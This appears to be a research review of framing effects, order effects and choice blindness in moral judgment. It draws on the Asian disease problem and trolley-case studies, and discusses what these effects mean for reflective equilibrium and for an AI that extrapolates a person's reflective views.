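# Malleability of moral judgment: framing, order effects and choice blindness

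## What are framing effects, order effects and choice blindness, and why do they matter for predicting ideal reflection?

A moral judgment is malleable when it changes with how a case is presented, even though the act being judged stays the same. Psychologists have closely studied three forms of this. People's verdicts can depend on the wording of a case (framing effects) or on which other case came first (order effects), and people sometimes defend an answer they never gave (choice blindness). Researchers have measured such effects in lay people and in professional philosophers. The findings bear on how far people should trust their own moral verdicts, and on whether an AI could work out what a person would conclude after ideal reflection and act on that.

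### The three effects

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts differently. A person might approve of an operation on hearing that 90 of 100 patients live and object to it on hearing that 10 of 100 die. This is an example of valence framing, which means describing the same outcome by its good side or its bad side. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) treats order as another feature of presentation that can change a judgment. This report names order effects separately because they work differently.

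An order effect is a change in someone's judgment of a case caused by which case they judged before it. Someone who normally wouldn't mind a lie told to a nosy neighbour might condemn it just after condemning a lie told to a spouse.

Choice blindness is the failure to report that someone has swapped one's answer for a different one, often while giving reasons for the swapped answer. For example, a respondent ticks "agree" beside a statement about euthanasia, the experimenter covertly moves the tick to "disagree", and the respondent reads the sheet back and explains why she disagrees. A question on which the experimenter secretly changes the answer is called a manipulated trial. The respondent's explanation may be a confabulation, a sincere statement of reasons that cannot have caused one's choice, since reasons for disagreeing did not cause her to tick "agree". A participant who notices the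 swap but plays along out of politeness still shows choice blindness as defined here, because she did not report the swap, but she is not confabulating, because her explanation is not sincere.

Framing and order affect a judgment while the person is forming it. Choice blindness occurs after the person has recorded a judgment, and it raises doubt about how well people know, or how firmly they hold, the positions they have just stated.

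Framing effects, order effects and choice blindness can change a person's moral judgment without giving her an argument. An argument offers a consideration that she can later cite and others can examine. Ordinary changes of mind usually have a similar basis, such as a new fact or a second look at a principle. Changing "90 live" to "10 die" adds no fact or consideration. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) studied influences that they assume philosophers "would not endorse as legitimate upon reflection". A workable test is therefore whether the person would accept the influence as a reason once she learned that it had moved her.

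The test is harder to apply to order effects. Judging one case can draw attention to a feature of the next, and a person might be glad to have noticed it. But two people who judge the same pair of cases in opposite orders have considered the same material by the end. If they still disagree, and only the order differed, neither can point to a consideration that the other lacked.

### The disease problem and the trolley cases

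Much of the research on wording goes back to a puzzle in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. It is usually called the "Asian disease" problem, after the wording of the original. People imagine that the United States is preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease that will probably kill 600 people, and they choose between two programs to fight it. One group reads descriptions of the programs in terms of lives saved, and another reads descriptions in terms of deaths.

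| | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Certain option | Program A: 200 people will be saved | Program C: 400 people will die |
| Gamble | Program B: 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | Program D: 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do |

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so A and C are the same program, as are B and D. The certain option and the gamble also have the same expected number of survivors, since a one-third chance of saving all 600 people averages out to 200. Preferring either the certain option or the gamble is defensible, but preferring both A to B and D to C is odd, because only the description has changed.

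Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people do this because they value outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral reference point, and each further life adds less to the felt gain or loss than the one before. The "saved" wording sets the reference point at 600 deaths. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the certain option. The "die" wording sets the reference point at no deaths, and 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble.

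The two wordings may not be equivalent. Program A's description doesn't mention the other 400 people and Program C's doesn't mention the other 200, so readers could fill those gaps in different ways. McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that critics have questioned whether such pairs convey the same information, but they add that when two frames are equivalent, a difference in verdict still counts against the reliability of the judgment. Schwitzgebel and Cushman use similar puzzles. In one, a disease threatens 800 people, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and a one-quarter chance of saving everyone. In another, a nuclear meltdown threatens 600 people.

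Studies of order effects typically use trolley cases, which derive from work by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's versions, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and the agent can save them by doing something that results in one person's death.

- In Switch, the agent flips a switch that diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person.
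- In Push, the agent shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack off a footbridge into the boxcar's path.
- In Drop, the agent pulls a lever that opens a trap door and drops one person into the boxcar's path.

Participants rate the action from 1, "extremely morally good", through 4, "neither good nor bad", to 7, "extremely morally bad".

Many people who think Push is worse than Switch appeal to the Doctrine of Double Effect, which says that harming someone as a means is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. A simple way to apply it is to imagine each case without the one person who is killed. In Switch, the five are still saved and nobody dies, because the sidetrack is empty. In Push, nothing stops the boxcar and the five die, so the hiker's death is a means of saving them. Drop gives the same result as Push. The two cases differ only in that Push involves bodily contact, which makes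 no difference under the doctrine. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore asked about contact separately, using what they call the Personal Principle, which concerns whether harming one person face to face to help several is better than, worse than or the same as doing it less directly.

The trolley cases differ in their facts, so a person who condemns Push and accepts Switch shows no framing effect. She may simply hold the Doctrine of Double Effect. She shows an order effect only if she would have judged Switch differently if she had seen Push first.

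### How experimenters measure the effects

Experimenters can't easily find out what someone's judgment would have been under a different version of a case, because nobody can judge the same case for the first time twice. In a between-subjects design, the experimenter therefore gives one group the "saved" wording and another group the "die" wording. If people were assigned to the groups at random, a difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the wording. In a within-subjects design, the same people see both versions, and the experimenter compares each person's two answers.

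In a within-subjects design, participants see both versions, so they may notice the resemblance and make their answers match, and the order of the versions may also affect their answers. A between-subjects design avoids these problems but yields only group averages. In an invented example, 60 percent choose the certain option under one wording and 40 percent under the other. At least 20 percent of people must then be sensitive to the wording, but the true share could be far higher, because some people may move in the opposite direction and cancel others out. This uncertainty matters a good deal for predicting individuals, and McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier review for treating a gap between groups as the chance that the wording decides a given person's verdict.

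Studies also use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the effect size d. It is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of answers around the average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If two groups rate Switch at 4.5 and 4.0 on the seven-point scale, and ratings typically spread by 1 point, then d, the difference divided by the spread, is 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher group gives a higher rating than about 69 percent of the lower group. The same d can be trivial or serious depending on where on the scale the shift occurs. A shift from 6.5 to 6.0 leaves an act firmly condemned, but a shift of the same size across the midpoint can turn mild approval into mild disapproval. McDonald and colleagues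 analyse the two designs separately because they consider the effect sizes not directly comparable.

### Reflective equilibrium and extrapolated volition

A natural response to these effects is that we should look to where a person would end up after thinking properly, not to their first reactions. In the standard philosophical account, thinking properly means adjusting one's judgments about cases and one's principles until they fit together. The political philosopher John Rawls called the resulting state reflective equilibrium.

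The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a method that starts with a person's considered judgments, meaning those made with adequate information, without fear or upset, and with nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for principles that would account for these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person can revise either. In the narrow version, the person makes only minor repairs to the initial judgments. Rawls favoured the wide version, in which the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology, and any initial judgment may be revised.

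Suppose someone accepts Switch and condemns Push, and tries to explain the two judgments with the Doctrine of Double Effect. The doctrine also commits her to condemning Drop. If she does condemn Drop, the doctrine gains support. If Drop seems fine to her, she has to either revise that judgment or give up the doctrine and look for a principle about bodily contact. Someone who began by judging Switch and Push alike has no difference for the doctrine to explain, and may never find it appealing.

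Rawls allowed that even one person might have no unique reflective equilibrium, and that the "course of reflection itself" might affect the principles she settles on, but he set the question aside. In response to the more specific worry about framing and order effects, defenders of the method argue that psychology is among the background theories, so a reflective person can learn about these effects and compensate for them. Whether people can do this is an empirical question.

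The idea that a machine should aim at something like this end point comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words but fail to help him. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should extend this reasoning to all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together, and then act where those wishes agree. It should hold back where a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable (he calls this "spread") or contradict one another ("muddle").

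An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, applies the idea to a single person and lists reflective equilibrium among its closest academic precursors. It also distinguishes valid arguments from "arguments that merely change our minds", such as, at the extreme, spiral patterns on a screen that hack a human brain. The two wordings of the disease problem are much harder to sort this way, because both are true and an honest doctor might use either.

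### Leverage

An extrapolating system is an AI that predicts what a person or group would conclude if they had better information and reflected for longer, and uses that prediction as its guide. Yudkowsky's proposal is the most ambitious version. An assistant that did this for one user would also be an extrapolating system.

Fred's boxes are an easy case for such a system because a single fact settles the matter, and Fred would presumably pick box B however he learned it. The disease problem has no such fact. Fred could know every relevant number and still lean towards the certain option on reading "saved" and towards the gamble on reading "die". To predict what he would conclude, the system therefore has to choose how to present the problem to him. It could show him both wordings, but one has to come first, and the order could also affect his answer. It could average over many simulated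 Freds, but then something has to determine how much each version counts.

Leverage is the range of conclusions such a system could reach about the same person by varying choices that the person's values do not settle. Fred would not want the system to lie to him, so conclusions it could reach only by lying do not count. He probably has no view on whether Switch should come before Push, so their order is one of the choices the system could vary. If all such choices lead to the same conclusion, leverage on the question is zero. If some lead him to accept the Doctrine of Double Effect and others lead him to reject it, the system's design partly determines what we call his reflective view. This can happen even if nobody intends to manipulate him. Leverage can be large on one question and absent on another.

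Yudkowsky anticipated part of this when he granted that different satisfactory starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable end points, or might all converge, and that the programmers' choice of mechanism matters either way. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, describes even phrases like "know more" as complicated and value-laden. It also discusses a person with circular preferences among pizza toppings. One suggestion is to work out what she would ask for once she understood the inconsistency. If her answer varied wildly with how it was explained to her, the fallback is something simpler, such as whatever she would pick with all the toppings in front of her. That is sensible for pizza, but it is less clear what the simpler option would be when the question is whether one may kill one person to save five.

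Tversky and Kahneman compare framing effects to changes in the apparent height of mountains. A hiker who sees two peaks trade places in apparent height as she walks knows that some of her impressions are wrong, because the peaks have true heights. People likewise want their preferences not to depend on the frame, but when they discover a conflict between frames, they are often unsure which preference to give up. Comparing the two wordings of the disease problem does not make the answer obvious. A system extrapolating a person's preferences would face the same uncertainty. How much this lets the system influence the result depends on how far presentation moves the person's judgment at first, and how much of that shift remains after the person has seen the alternatives and kept thinking.

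## How much does the wording of a case change moral judgments?

In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment with the disease problem, 72 percent of the people who read the "saved" wording chose the certain option, compared with 22 percent of those who read the "die" wording. The gap is 50 percentage points, so the wording must have decided the choice for at least about half of the participants. The result is famous partly because the effect is so large. Later experiments, most of which use the disease problem or something close to it, confirm that wording matters but usually find a much smaller effect.

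### Trolley cases in "kill" and "save" wording

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tried a similar change on dilemmas in which one or another set of people had to die. Half of their participants read a "kill" wording and half a "save" wording, with identical outcomes. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, a review of framing research, reports that in Switch, more people agreed with diverting the trolley when the text described this as saving the five than when it described it as killing the one. Petrinovich and O'Neill report that the wording strongly influenced the answers, but they add that across their experiments on both wording and order, the effects "were not always large nor did they always appear".

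The trolley result is arguably more troubling than the disease result, because the wording of Switch changes whether people are willing to cause a death, while the wording of the disease problem changes how willing they are to gamble when both programs are defensible.

In both experiments, though, participants said what they would choose or how they would resolve the problem, not whether an act was morally right or wrong. Such answers can mix moral considerations with practical ones, so Demaree-Cotton leaves both experiments out of her calculations. She also suspects that questions about choices and preferences produce larger effects than questions about moral beliefs.

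### What 146 experiments found on average

The broadest estimate comes from McDonald and colleagues, who searched three databases for experiments on valence framing. The 109 articles they kept, out of 3,613, contained 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment had to keep the expected outcome the same under both wordings and concern a moral matter such as harm, fairness or dishonesty. The researchers counted an effect as positive if it was in the same direction as Tversky and Kahneman's. Trolley cases involve no gamble, so for those they treated saving the larger number as the counterpart of the certain option.

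In the between-subjects experiments the average effect was d = 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.57. For a choice between two options, one can translate d into percentages by way of the odds. In the 1981 experiment, the odds of choosing the certain option were 72 to 28 (2.57) under the "saved" wording and 22 to 78 (0.28) under the "die" wording. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of about 9.1. A standard conversion is then

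d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

which comes to about 1.2 for the 1981 result. Running the formula backwards for a choice centred on 50 percent, d = 0.50 means that about 39 percent choose an option under one wording and 61 percent under the other. That is enough to change which option wins a vote. The same d matters less where opinion is lopsided. If 90 percent of people favour an option under one wording, d = 0.50 in its favour raises the figure only to about 96 percent.

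Results also vary widely around the average. McDonald and colleagues estimate that about 80 percent of the variation among the between-subjects results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. They put the variance of the true effects at 0.10, a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.50, 95 percent of them lie between roughly −0.1 and 1.1. At the bottom of that range, wording does nothing or slightly reverses the usual pattern. At the top, if a choice is evenly balanced overall, 27 percent of people pick an option under one wording and 73 percent pick it under the other.

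McDonald and colleagues tested whether several features separated the strong effects from the weak ones. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature didn't matter.

| Comparison (between-subjects experiments) | Average d | p |
|---|---|---|
| Human lives at risk / no lives at risk | 0.51 / 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Original disease problem / all other cases | 0.55 / 0.46 | 0.02 |
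| Original disease problem / modified versions of it | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Students / non-students | 0.52 / 0.46 | 0.47 |
| In person / online | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.96 |

The only clear difference is between the original disease problem and all the other cases, and it is small compared with the variation between experiments. The researchers could not test whether men and women differ, because too many studies omitted the numbers. They also could not test whether it matters that one option is certain and the other risky, because nearly all the cases have that structure.

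The lack of variety among the cases is a serious limitation. Of the 243 effect sizes in the comparison between the original disease problem and all other cases, 116 come from the original and 91 from modified versions, which change the number of lives or replace the disease with another catastrophe, leaving only 36 for every other kind of moral case. McDonald and colleagues give no separate average for those 36, but a rough estimate from the averages they do give is (127 × 0.46 − 91 × 0.53) / 36, or about 0.3. This estimate treats every effect size as equally informative, which their own analysis does not, so it only weakly suggests that wording matters less outside the disease problem and its modified versions.

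It is also debatable how many of these answers are moral judgments. The selection criteria exclude studies in which participants merely make a choice, yet in the original disease problem participants say only which program they favour. McDonald and colleagues seem to include it because they count medical decisions on another person's behalf as moral judgments. That is reasonable, since the choice concerns who lives and who dies. But a reader who agrees with Demaree-Cotton would have to set aside much of the data, and would find little evidence in the pooled figure about judgments of right and wrong.

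### Publication bias and the large replications

Journals tend to publish striking results more readily than weak ones. A small experiment needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if weak results go unpublished, the small experiments that are published will exaggerate the effect. McDonald and colleagues found signs of this. Small experiments with weak effects were scarce, and many results clustered along the conventional threshold for significance, which is unlikely by chance.

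McDonald and colleagues corrected for the bias using a method called trim-and-fill. It is based on the assumption that, if journals published everything, the results of small experiments would scatter evenly on either side of the average. The analyst adds imaginary experiments on the sparse side until the scatter is even, then recalculates the average. McDonald and colleagues added 93, which made up 28 percent of the enlarged set. The average fell to d = 0.22, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.28. For a choice centred on 50 percent, that is about 45 percent under one wording and 55 percent under the other.

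This is a substantial cut, but trim-and-fill can correct too much or too little. If the scatter is uneven because researchers who ran small experiments happened to use cases with stronger effects, the method would fill in studies that never existed and correct too much. That is a real possibility when the true effects vary as widely as they do here. The method may also leave some bias in place, because a cluster at the significance threshold suggests that researchers or journals selected significant results, and trim-and-fill doesn't model that kind of selection. Methods that estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, or that extrapolate from small studies to an imaginary study with no sampling error, could give noticeably different answers from the same data. The interval from 0.16 to 0.28 includes none of this uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the method's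 assumptions were true.

Large replications that report their results regardless of outcome offer a better check. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, tested thirteen well-known effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 from the United States and 11 from other countries. They dropped the word "Asian" from the disease problem and replaced "the United States" with the participants' country. The framing effect replicated, and its size varied little between samples. Across the thirteen effects, results depended far more on which effect the researchers tested than on whom they tested or where. The disease problem has since replicated during a real epidemic too. A replication database lists four successful replications of Tversky and Kahneman's paper, including one by Otterbring and colleagues (2021), who found the effect with both real and hypothetical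 diseases.

The same project also tested a wording effect on free speech. In 1941, 62 percent of Americans said no when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46 percent said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found a larger effect than the original, though it varied more between samples. Two claims about subtler influences failed in the same sessions. Seeing an American flag did not make people more conservative, and seeing a faint picture of banknotes did not make them more favourable to the existing social system. The philosopher Joshua Knobe argues in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (2025) that small changes in a person's surroundings do not change moral judgments in the way psychologists once believed, whereas the research on framing still looks solid.

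The most recent large test is DeKay (2026), *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, which analysed the answers of 1,697 American adults to four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire that threatened animals. With the usual wording, people chose the gamble 23.8 percent of the time when the outcomes were described as gains and 47.5 percent of the time when they were described as losses, which is a d of about 0.6 by the conversion above. Only one of the four problems puts human lives at risk, so the figure isn't purely about moral choices. Still, it is close to McDonald and colleagues' uncorrected average for the disease problem and far above 0.22, so the trim-and-fill correction is probably too severe for that problem. For the less-studied moral cases, which have no comparable replications, 0.22 could be about right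 or even too high.

### When the same person sees both wordings

A gap between groups given different wordings could mean that everyone is slightly susceptible to wording, or that a minority follows it almost every time while the rest ignore it. Demaree-Cotton notes that a person may be able to live with being led astray in a fifth of her judgments, but not with a one-in-five chance of being led astray in all of them. Researchers need within-subjects studies to distinguish the two possibilities.

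There are few of them. McDonald and colleagues found only 19 articles with a within-subjects design, against 86 with a between-subjects design. The average within-subjects effect was d = 0.67, with a wide confidence interval (0.45 to 0.89) and even more variation between experiments. It would be a mistake to conclude that wording has more influence on people who see both versions. In a within-subjects study, d is the average change in a person's answers divided by the standard deviation of those changes, and people who give high ratings under one wording tend to give high ratings under the other. If the spread of answers is the same under both wordings and r is the correlation between a person's two answers, then

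within-subjects d = between-subjects d / √(2(1 − r))

If people's answers to the two wordings correlate at r = 0.75, a between-subjects d of 0.50 becomes a within-subjects d of about 0.71, even though the average answer moves by the same amount.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of moral framing effect within subjects because they thought comparisons between groups could not show how widespread the effects are. They conclude only that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. They also describe all earlier empirical work on moral framing as between-subjects, which is hard to reconcile with the 19 articles in the meta-analysis, which Sinnott-Armstrong co-authored. Perhaps they did not count studies of the disease problem as studies of moral judgment.

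Inattention alone cannot easily explain a shift that appears even when people can compare the two wordings. But people also change their answers for no particular reason, so measuring how often wording changes an individual's verdict requires a comparison group that answers the same wording twice. Without that baseline, the number of people who switch will overstate the influence of wording, and the average change will understate it if people move in opposite directions. Someone predicting individual judgments would need this evidence most, but it is the scarcest in the literature.

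### Do the two wordings mean the same thing?

All of this assumes that the two versions of a case state the same facts, and sometimes they don't. In a trolley study by Nadelhoffer and Feltz, which Demaree-Cotton includes in her table, 65 percent of people thought it permissible to kill one person to save five when the agent was "you", and 90 percent when the agent was "John". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a framing effect, because readers know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about John's. Wording can also change the question. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara and colleagues (2010) had online participants judge 15 cases using one of four adjectives, and people were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". An act can be wrong without being forbidden, so these answers need not conflict.

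The psychologist David Mandel argues that even the disease problem's two wordings don't describe the same outcomes. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved, since some of the others might survive too, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will die. On that reading, Program A saves 200 people or more and Program C saves 200 or fewer, so it is sensible to prefer A to the gamble and the gamble to C.

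Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the usual wording, 58 percent of his participants chose the certain option in the "saved" version and 26 percent in the "die" version. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 percent. The gap halved, but with only about 38 people in each group, a reduction of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.29). In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect with "exactly" included. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years and had always found the effect.

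Mandel also asked participants how they had understood the numbers. The standard effect appeared among those who took them to mean "at least" but not among those who took them as exact. The "exactly" experiments are better evidence on this point because they randomly assigned who saw the word. Here, participants were not assigned a reading, and those who took the numbers as exact may be more careful readers in general, who might resist framing for other reasons.

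DeKay used a cleaner remedy and stated both halves of every outcome. One version said in effect that 200 people are saved and 400 are not saved, and the other that 200 people do not die and 400 die. This wording leaves no room to read "200" as "at least 200". Earlier studies had mostly found that the framing effect disappears with complete descriptions, but they were small, typically with fewer than 100 people. Among the 477 people who saw complete descriptions in DeKay's study, people chose the gamble 25.0 percent of the time with "saved" and 34.9 percent with "die". The effect was statistically significant in three of his four problems.

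| Test | Chose certain option, "saved" or gain wording | Chose certain option, "die" or loss wording | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, usual wording | 58% | 26% | 0.75 |
| Mandel, with "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 0.36 |
| Simonsohn's classes, with "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 0.90 |
| DeKay, usual wording | 76% | 53% | 0.59 |
| DeKay, both halves stated | 75% | 65% | 0.26 |

Incomplete descriptions therefore seem to account for more than half of the usual effect in DeKay's data. To explain the rest, he suggests that readers find "400 people will not be saved" less bad than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" less good than "nobody will die". The "saved" wording would then still favour the certain option, and the "die" wording the gamble. DeKay did not preregister this model, but it also fitted the data from an earlier experiment better than most of its rivals.

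The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie object that even when descriptions are complete, people can learn different things from logically equivalent statements by considering why the speaker chose those words. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener can reasonably infer from "half empty" that it was. A patient whose surgeon says that 90 of 100 people live may infer that the surgeon thinks well of the operation. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023) groups such explanations together as "communicative-pragmatic" accounts, on which people fill in unstated relevant information. Whoever wrote DeKay's descriptions still had to choose between "not saved" and "die", and readers could have inferred something from the choice.

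This objection is a better defense of the participants' reasoning than of their verdicts. Experimenters assign the wording at random, so a hint that would be informative in a clinic is misleading here. A person who follows it has reasoned sensibly but still reached a conclusion that depends on which wording they happened to get. McDonald and colleagues add that critics have to make the objection case by case, and that it doesn't change the measured size of the effects. Both points seem right. The objection bears on whether the effects show that people are irrational, and much less on how far a change of wording will shift their judgments.

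Three studies tried to let people observe outcomes in the disease problem directly by having them draw sample results from each program. Their results conflicted on whether the framing effect shrinks, persists or reverses. Kühberger (2021), in *Risky choice framing by experience*, argues that none of them removed the description, because each draw showed a summary such as "200 people saved". If participants instead saw the fate of one person at a time, the two programs would look the same, since each person has a one-in-three chance of living under either. Participants could then no longer tell the certain option from the gamble, so this problem, at least, may have no neutral version.

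What a description leaves out can affect judgments more than whether it is worded in terms of saving or dying. DeKay also tested versions that stated only one half of each option. In terms of the 600-person problem, one group read that 200 people are saved under one program and that there is a 2/3 chance nobody is saved under the other, and 11 percent of choices went to the gamble. Another group read that 400 people die under one program and that there is a 1/3 chance nobody dies under the other, and 82 percent of choices went to the gamble. Even within the "saved" wording, changing which halves were mentioned moved the figure from 11 to 62 percent. These descriptions are not equivalent, because each omits something the reader would have to work out, but they are all true of the same two programs. An extrapolating system that summarised the problem for someone could use any of them without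 saying anything false. Stating both halves of every outcome would remove most of that freedom, but on DeKay's figures the choice between "saved" and "die" would still change about one answer in ten.

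## Why does the order of cases change the verdict, and which verdicts move?

Even when cases are fully described, people have to judge one before another. In trolley experiments, people approve less of diverting the trolley in Switch if they have just judged Push, but they judge Push about as harshly whether or not they have just judged Switch.

### The asymmetry between Switch and Push

Petrinovich and O'Neill presented three series of dilemmas, each in two orders, and asked how strongly people agreed with the proposed act on a scale from −5 to +5. One series consisted of Switch and two medical cases in which killing a healthy person would save five dying people. People who judged Switch first rated it 2.9 on average and those who judged it last rated it 1.5, while ratings of the medical cases barely changed with the order.

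The original paper reported a clear order effect only for a series whose dilemmas were all of one kind. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed the data case by case and found that in every series, the rating of at least one case changed with the order. In these cases, people on average approved of the act, but rated it lower when it came right after an act they rejected. Not every such case showed the effect, and singling out cases after the fact makes chance findings more likely, so the pattern needed testing on new data.

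*An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem* (Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 2008) reports an Italian experiment in which 62 law students judged both Switch and Push. Of the 35 who read Switch first, 94 percent called pulling the lever morally acceptable, against 78 percent of the 27 who read Push first. For Push, 48 percent approved when it came first and 46 percent when it came second. The gap for Switch comes from only a few students, and an exact test on the counts gives p = 0.07. The difference was clearer when students were asked about intention. In the Switch-first group, 29 percent said that pulling the lever would be intentionally killing the one person, against 59 percent of the Push-first group.

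*The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment* (Lombrozo, 2009) found the same drop in Switch while studying something else, so the result is less likely to have been published only because it was striking. *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann, 2014) later reported larger online experiments. All these studies used six-point scales, on which higher numbers mean more approval and the midpoint is 3.5.

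| Experiment | People | Switch first | Switch after Push | d | Push first | Push after Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lombrozo | 112 | 4.59 | 3.80 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Wiegmann and colleagues, series of five cases | 50 | 4.08 | 2.68 | 0.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Wiegmann and Waldmann, three lives at stake | 172 | 4.40 | 3.51 | 0.63 | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| The same, repeated | 141 | 4.52 | 3.39 | 0.79 | 2.41 | 2.70 |
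| The same, 1,000 lives at stake | 173 | 4.94 | 3.66 | 0.87 | 3.08 | 3.37 |

The drop in Switch is larger than the average valence framing effect of 0.50, though none of these figures is corrected for publication bias. None of the changes in Push is statistically significant, but Push rose slightly in each of the last three rows, so we can't conclude that it never changes.

The largest effect comes from the series of five cases, in which Wiegmann and colleagues placed three intermediate cases between Push and Switch so that each differed only a little from the next. Participants saw one case at a time on a computer and could not go back. When the series began with Switch, 17 of 25 people agreed that the agent should divert the train. When it began with Push, 8 of 25 did. A separate group of 20 who judged Switch alone gave it an average rating of 4.45, close to the Switch-first figure, so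 the change came from starting with Push. Because the groups were small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 60 percentage points.

Individual answers show how this happened. People were much more likely to stick with a "no" than with a "yes". Twenty people rejected the act in Push at the start, and only three of them switched to agreement at any point later. In the other direction, 11 of the 17 people who accepted Switch were rejecting the act by the time they reached Push. The researchers suspect that the small steps made it hard to see any case as fundamentally different from the one before. That is plausible, but they did not compare small steps with large ones, and their participants also judged more cases than those in the two-case experiments.

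The results for Trap, one of the intermediate cases, led to a change in the proposed pattern. People who judged Trap alone slightly disapproved of the act (3.4), but its rating fell from 3.24 to 2.12 when the series began with Push. A verdict can therefore change even if it was never favourable, as long as the case before it seems worse.

Verdicts on Loop, which Thomson devised to challenge the Doctrine of Double Effect, also change with order. The agent diverts the trolley onto a side track, as in Switch, but this track curves back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man standing there. His death is a means of saving them, so the act is wrong under the doctrine. If diverting the trolley nevertheless seems fine, that counts against the doctrine. Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Trolley in Order*, found that people judge Loop more harshly after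 Push than after Switch, and they argue that this undermines Loop's use as evidence. A person seeking reflective equilibrium could see Loop as a counterexample to the doctrine after considering Switch, but as support for it after considering Push.

### Consistency and strength of feeling

One explanation is that people want to be consistent, or at least to look consistent. The same number of lives is at stake in both cases, so someone who has answered the first feels bound to give a similar answer to the second. If this were the whole explanation, judging Switch first would soften the verdict on Push as much as judging Push first hardens the verdict on Switch.

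Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), who found order effects in professional philosophers too, proposed a consistency explanation in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that allows for the asymmetry. They suggested that the verdict on Push is stronger than the verdict on Switch because an emotional reaction backs it. People who have just condemned Push will therefore give up their milder approval of Switch to stay consistent, but approving of Switch first won't make them give up their aversion to Push.

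Wiegmann and Waldmann tested a related idea, that confident verdicts influence less confident ones, by raising the number of people the agent could save from three to 1,000. This moved the average rating of Push close to the midpoint and that of Switch further from it. If the idea were right, Switch should now have influenced Push, and Push should no longer have influenced Switch. The usual asymmetry remained, as the last row of the table shows. However, the researchers inferred confidence from the position of the average rating, and an average near the midpoint can result from some people firmly approving and others firmly disapproving.

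Emotion alone might cause the effect, since a feeling that Push arouses could linger while people read Switch. Wiegmann and Waldmann cite two studies from 2013 that found no difference in emotional involvement between the two cases. Mihailov and colleagues (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, also report order effects when the agent sacrifices objects, which should arouse little emotion. Some of their effects were symmetric, with each case influencing the other, and they say they cannot yet explain this.

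Wiegmann and colleagues also suggest that people may feel a need to justify a prohibition but not a permission. Someone who forbids pushing the man may tell herself that one must not kill an innocent person, and then apply this rule to Switch. Someone who starts by permitting the diversion has no rule to apply to the next case. This would explain the asymmetry, but their experiment did not test it.

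### What the first case makes salient

Wiegmann and Waldmann think order matters because the first case draws attention to one part of the second. The effect depends on how the good and bad outcomes of an act are connected.

In Switch, the death is a side effect, so a reader can think about the rescue or the death without the other. In Push, the death is a step towards the rescue. A reader can think about the shove and the death without the rescue, but cannot work out how the shove saves anyone without thinking about the death.

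People who read Switch by itself mostly see a rescue, and people who read Push by itself mostly see a killing. According to the theory, the reader carries this emphasis over to the next case if that case has a matching part that can stand alone. Reading Push first makes the link between the act and the death stand out in Switch, so approval of Switch falls. Reading Switch first doesn't change the verdict on Push, because the reader has no separate rescue to pick out in Push. The theory also requires people to evaluate the two cases differently when they read each one alone, since otherwise the order would have no difference in emphasis to carry over.

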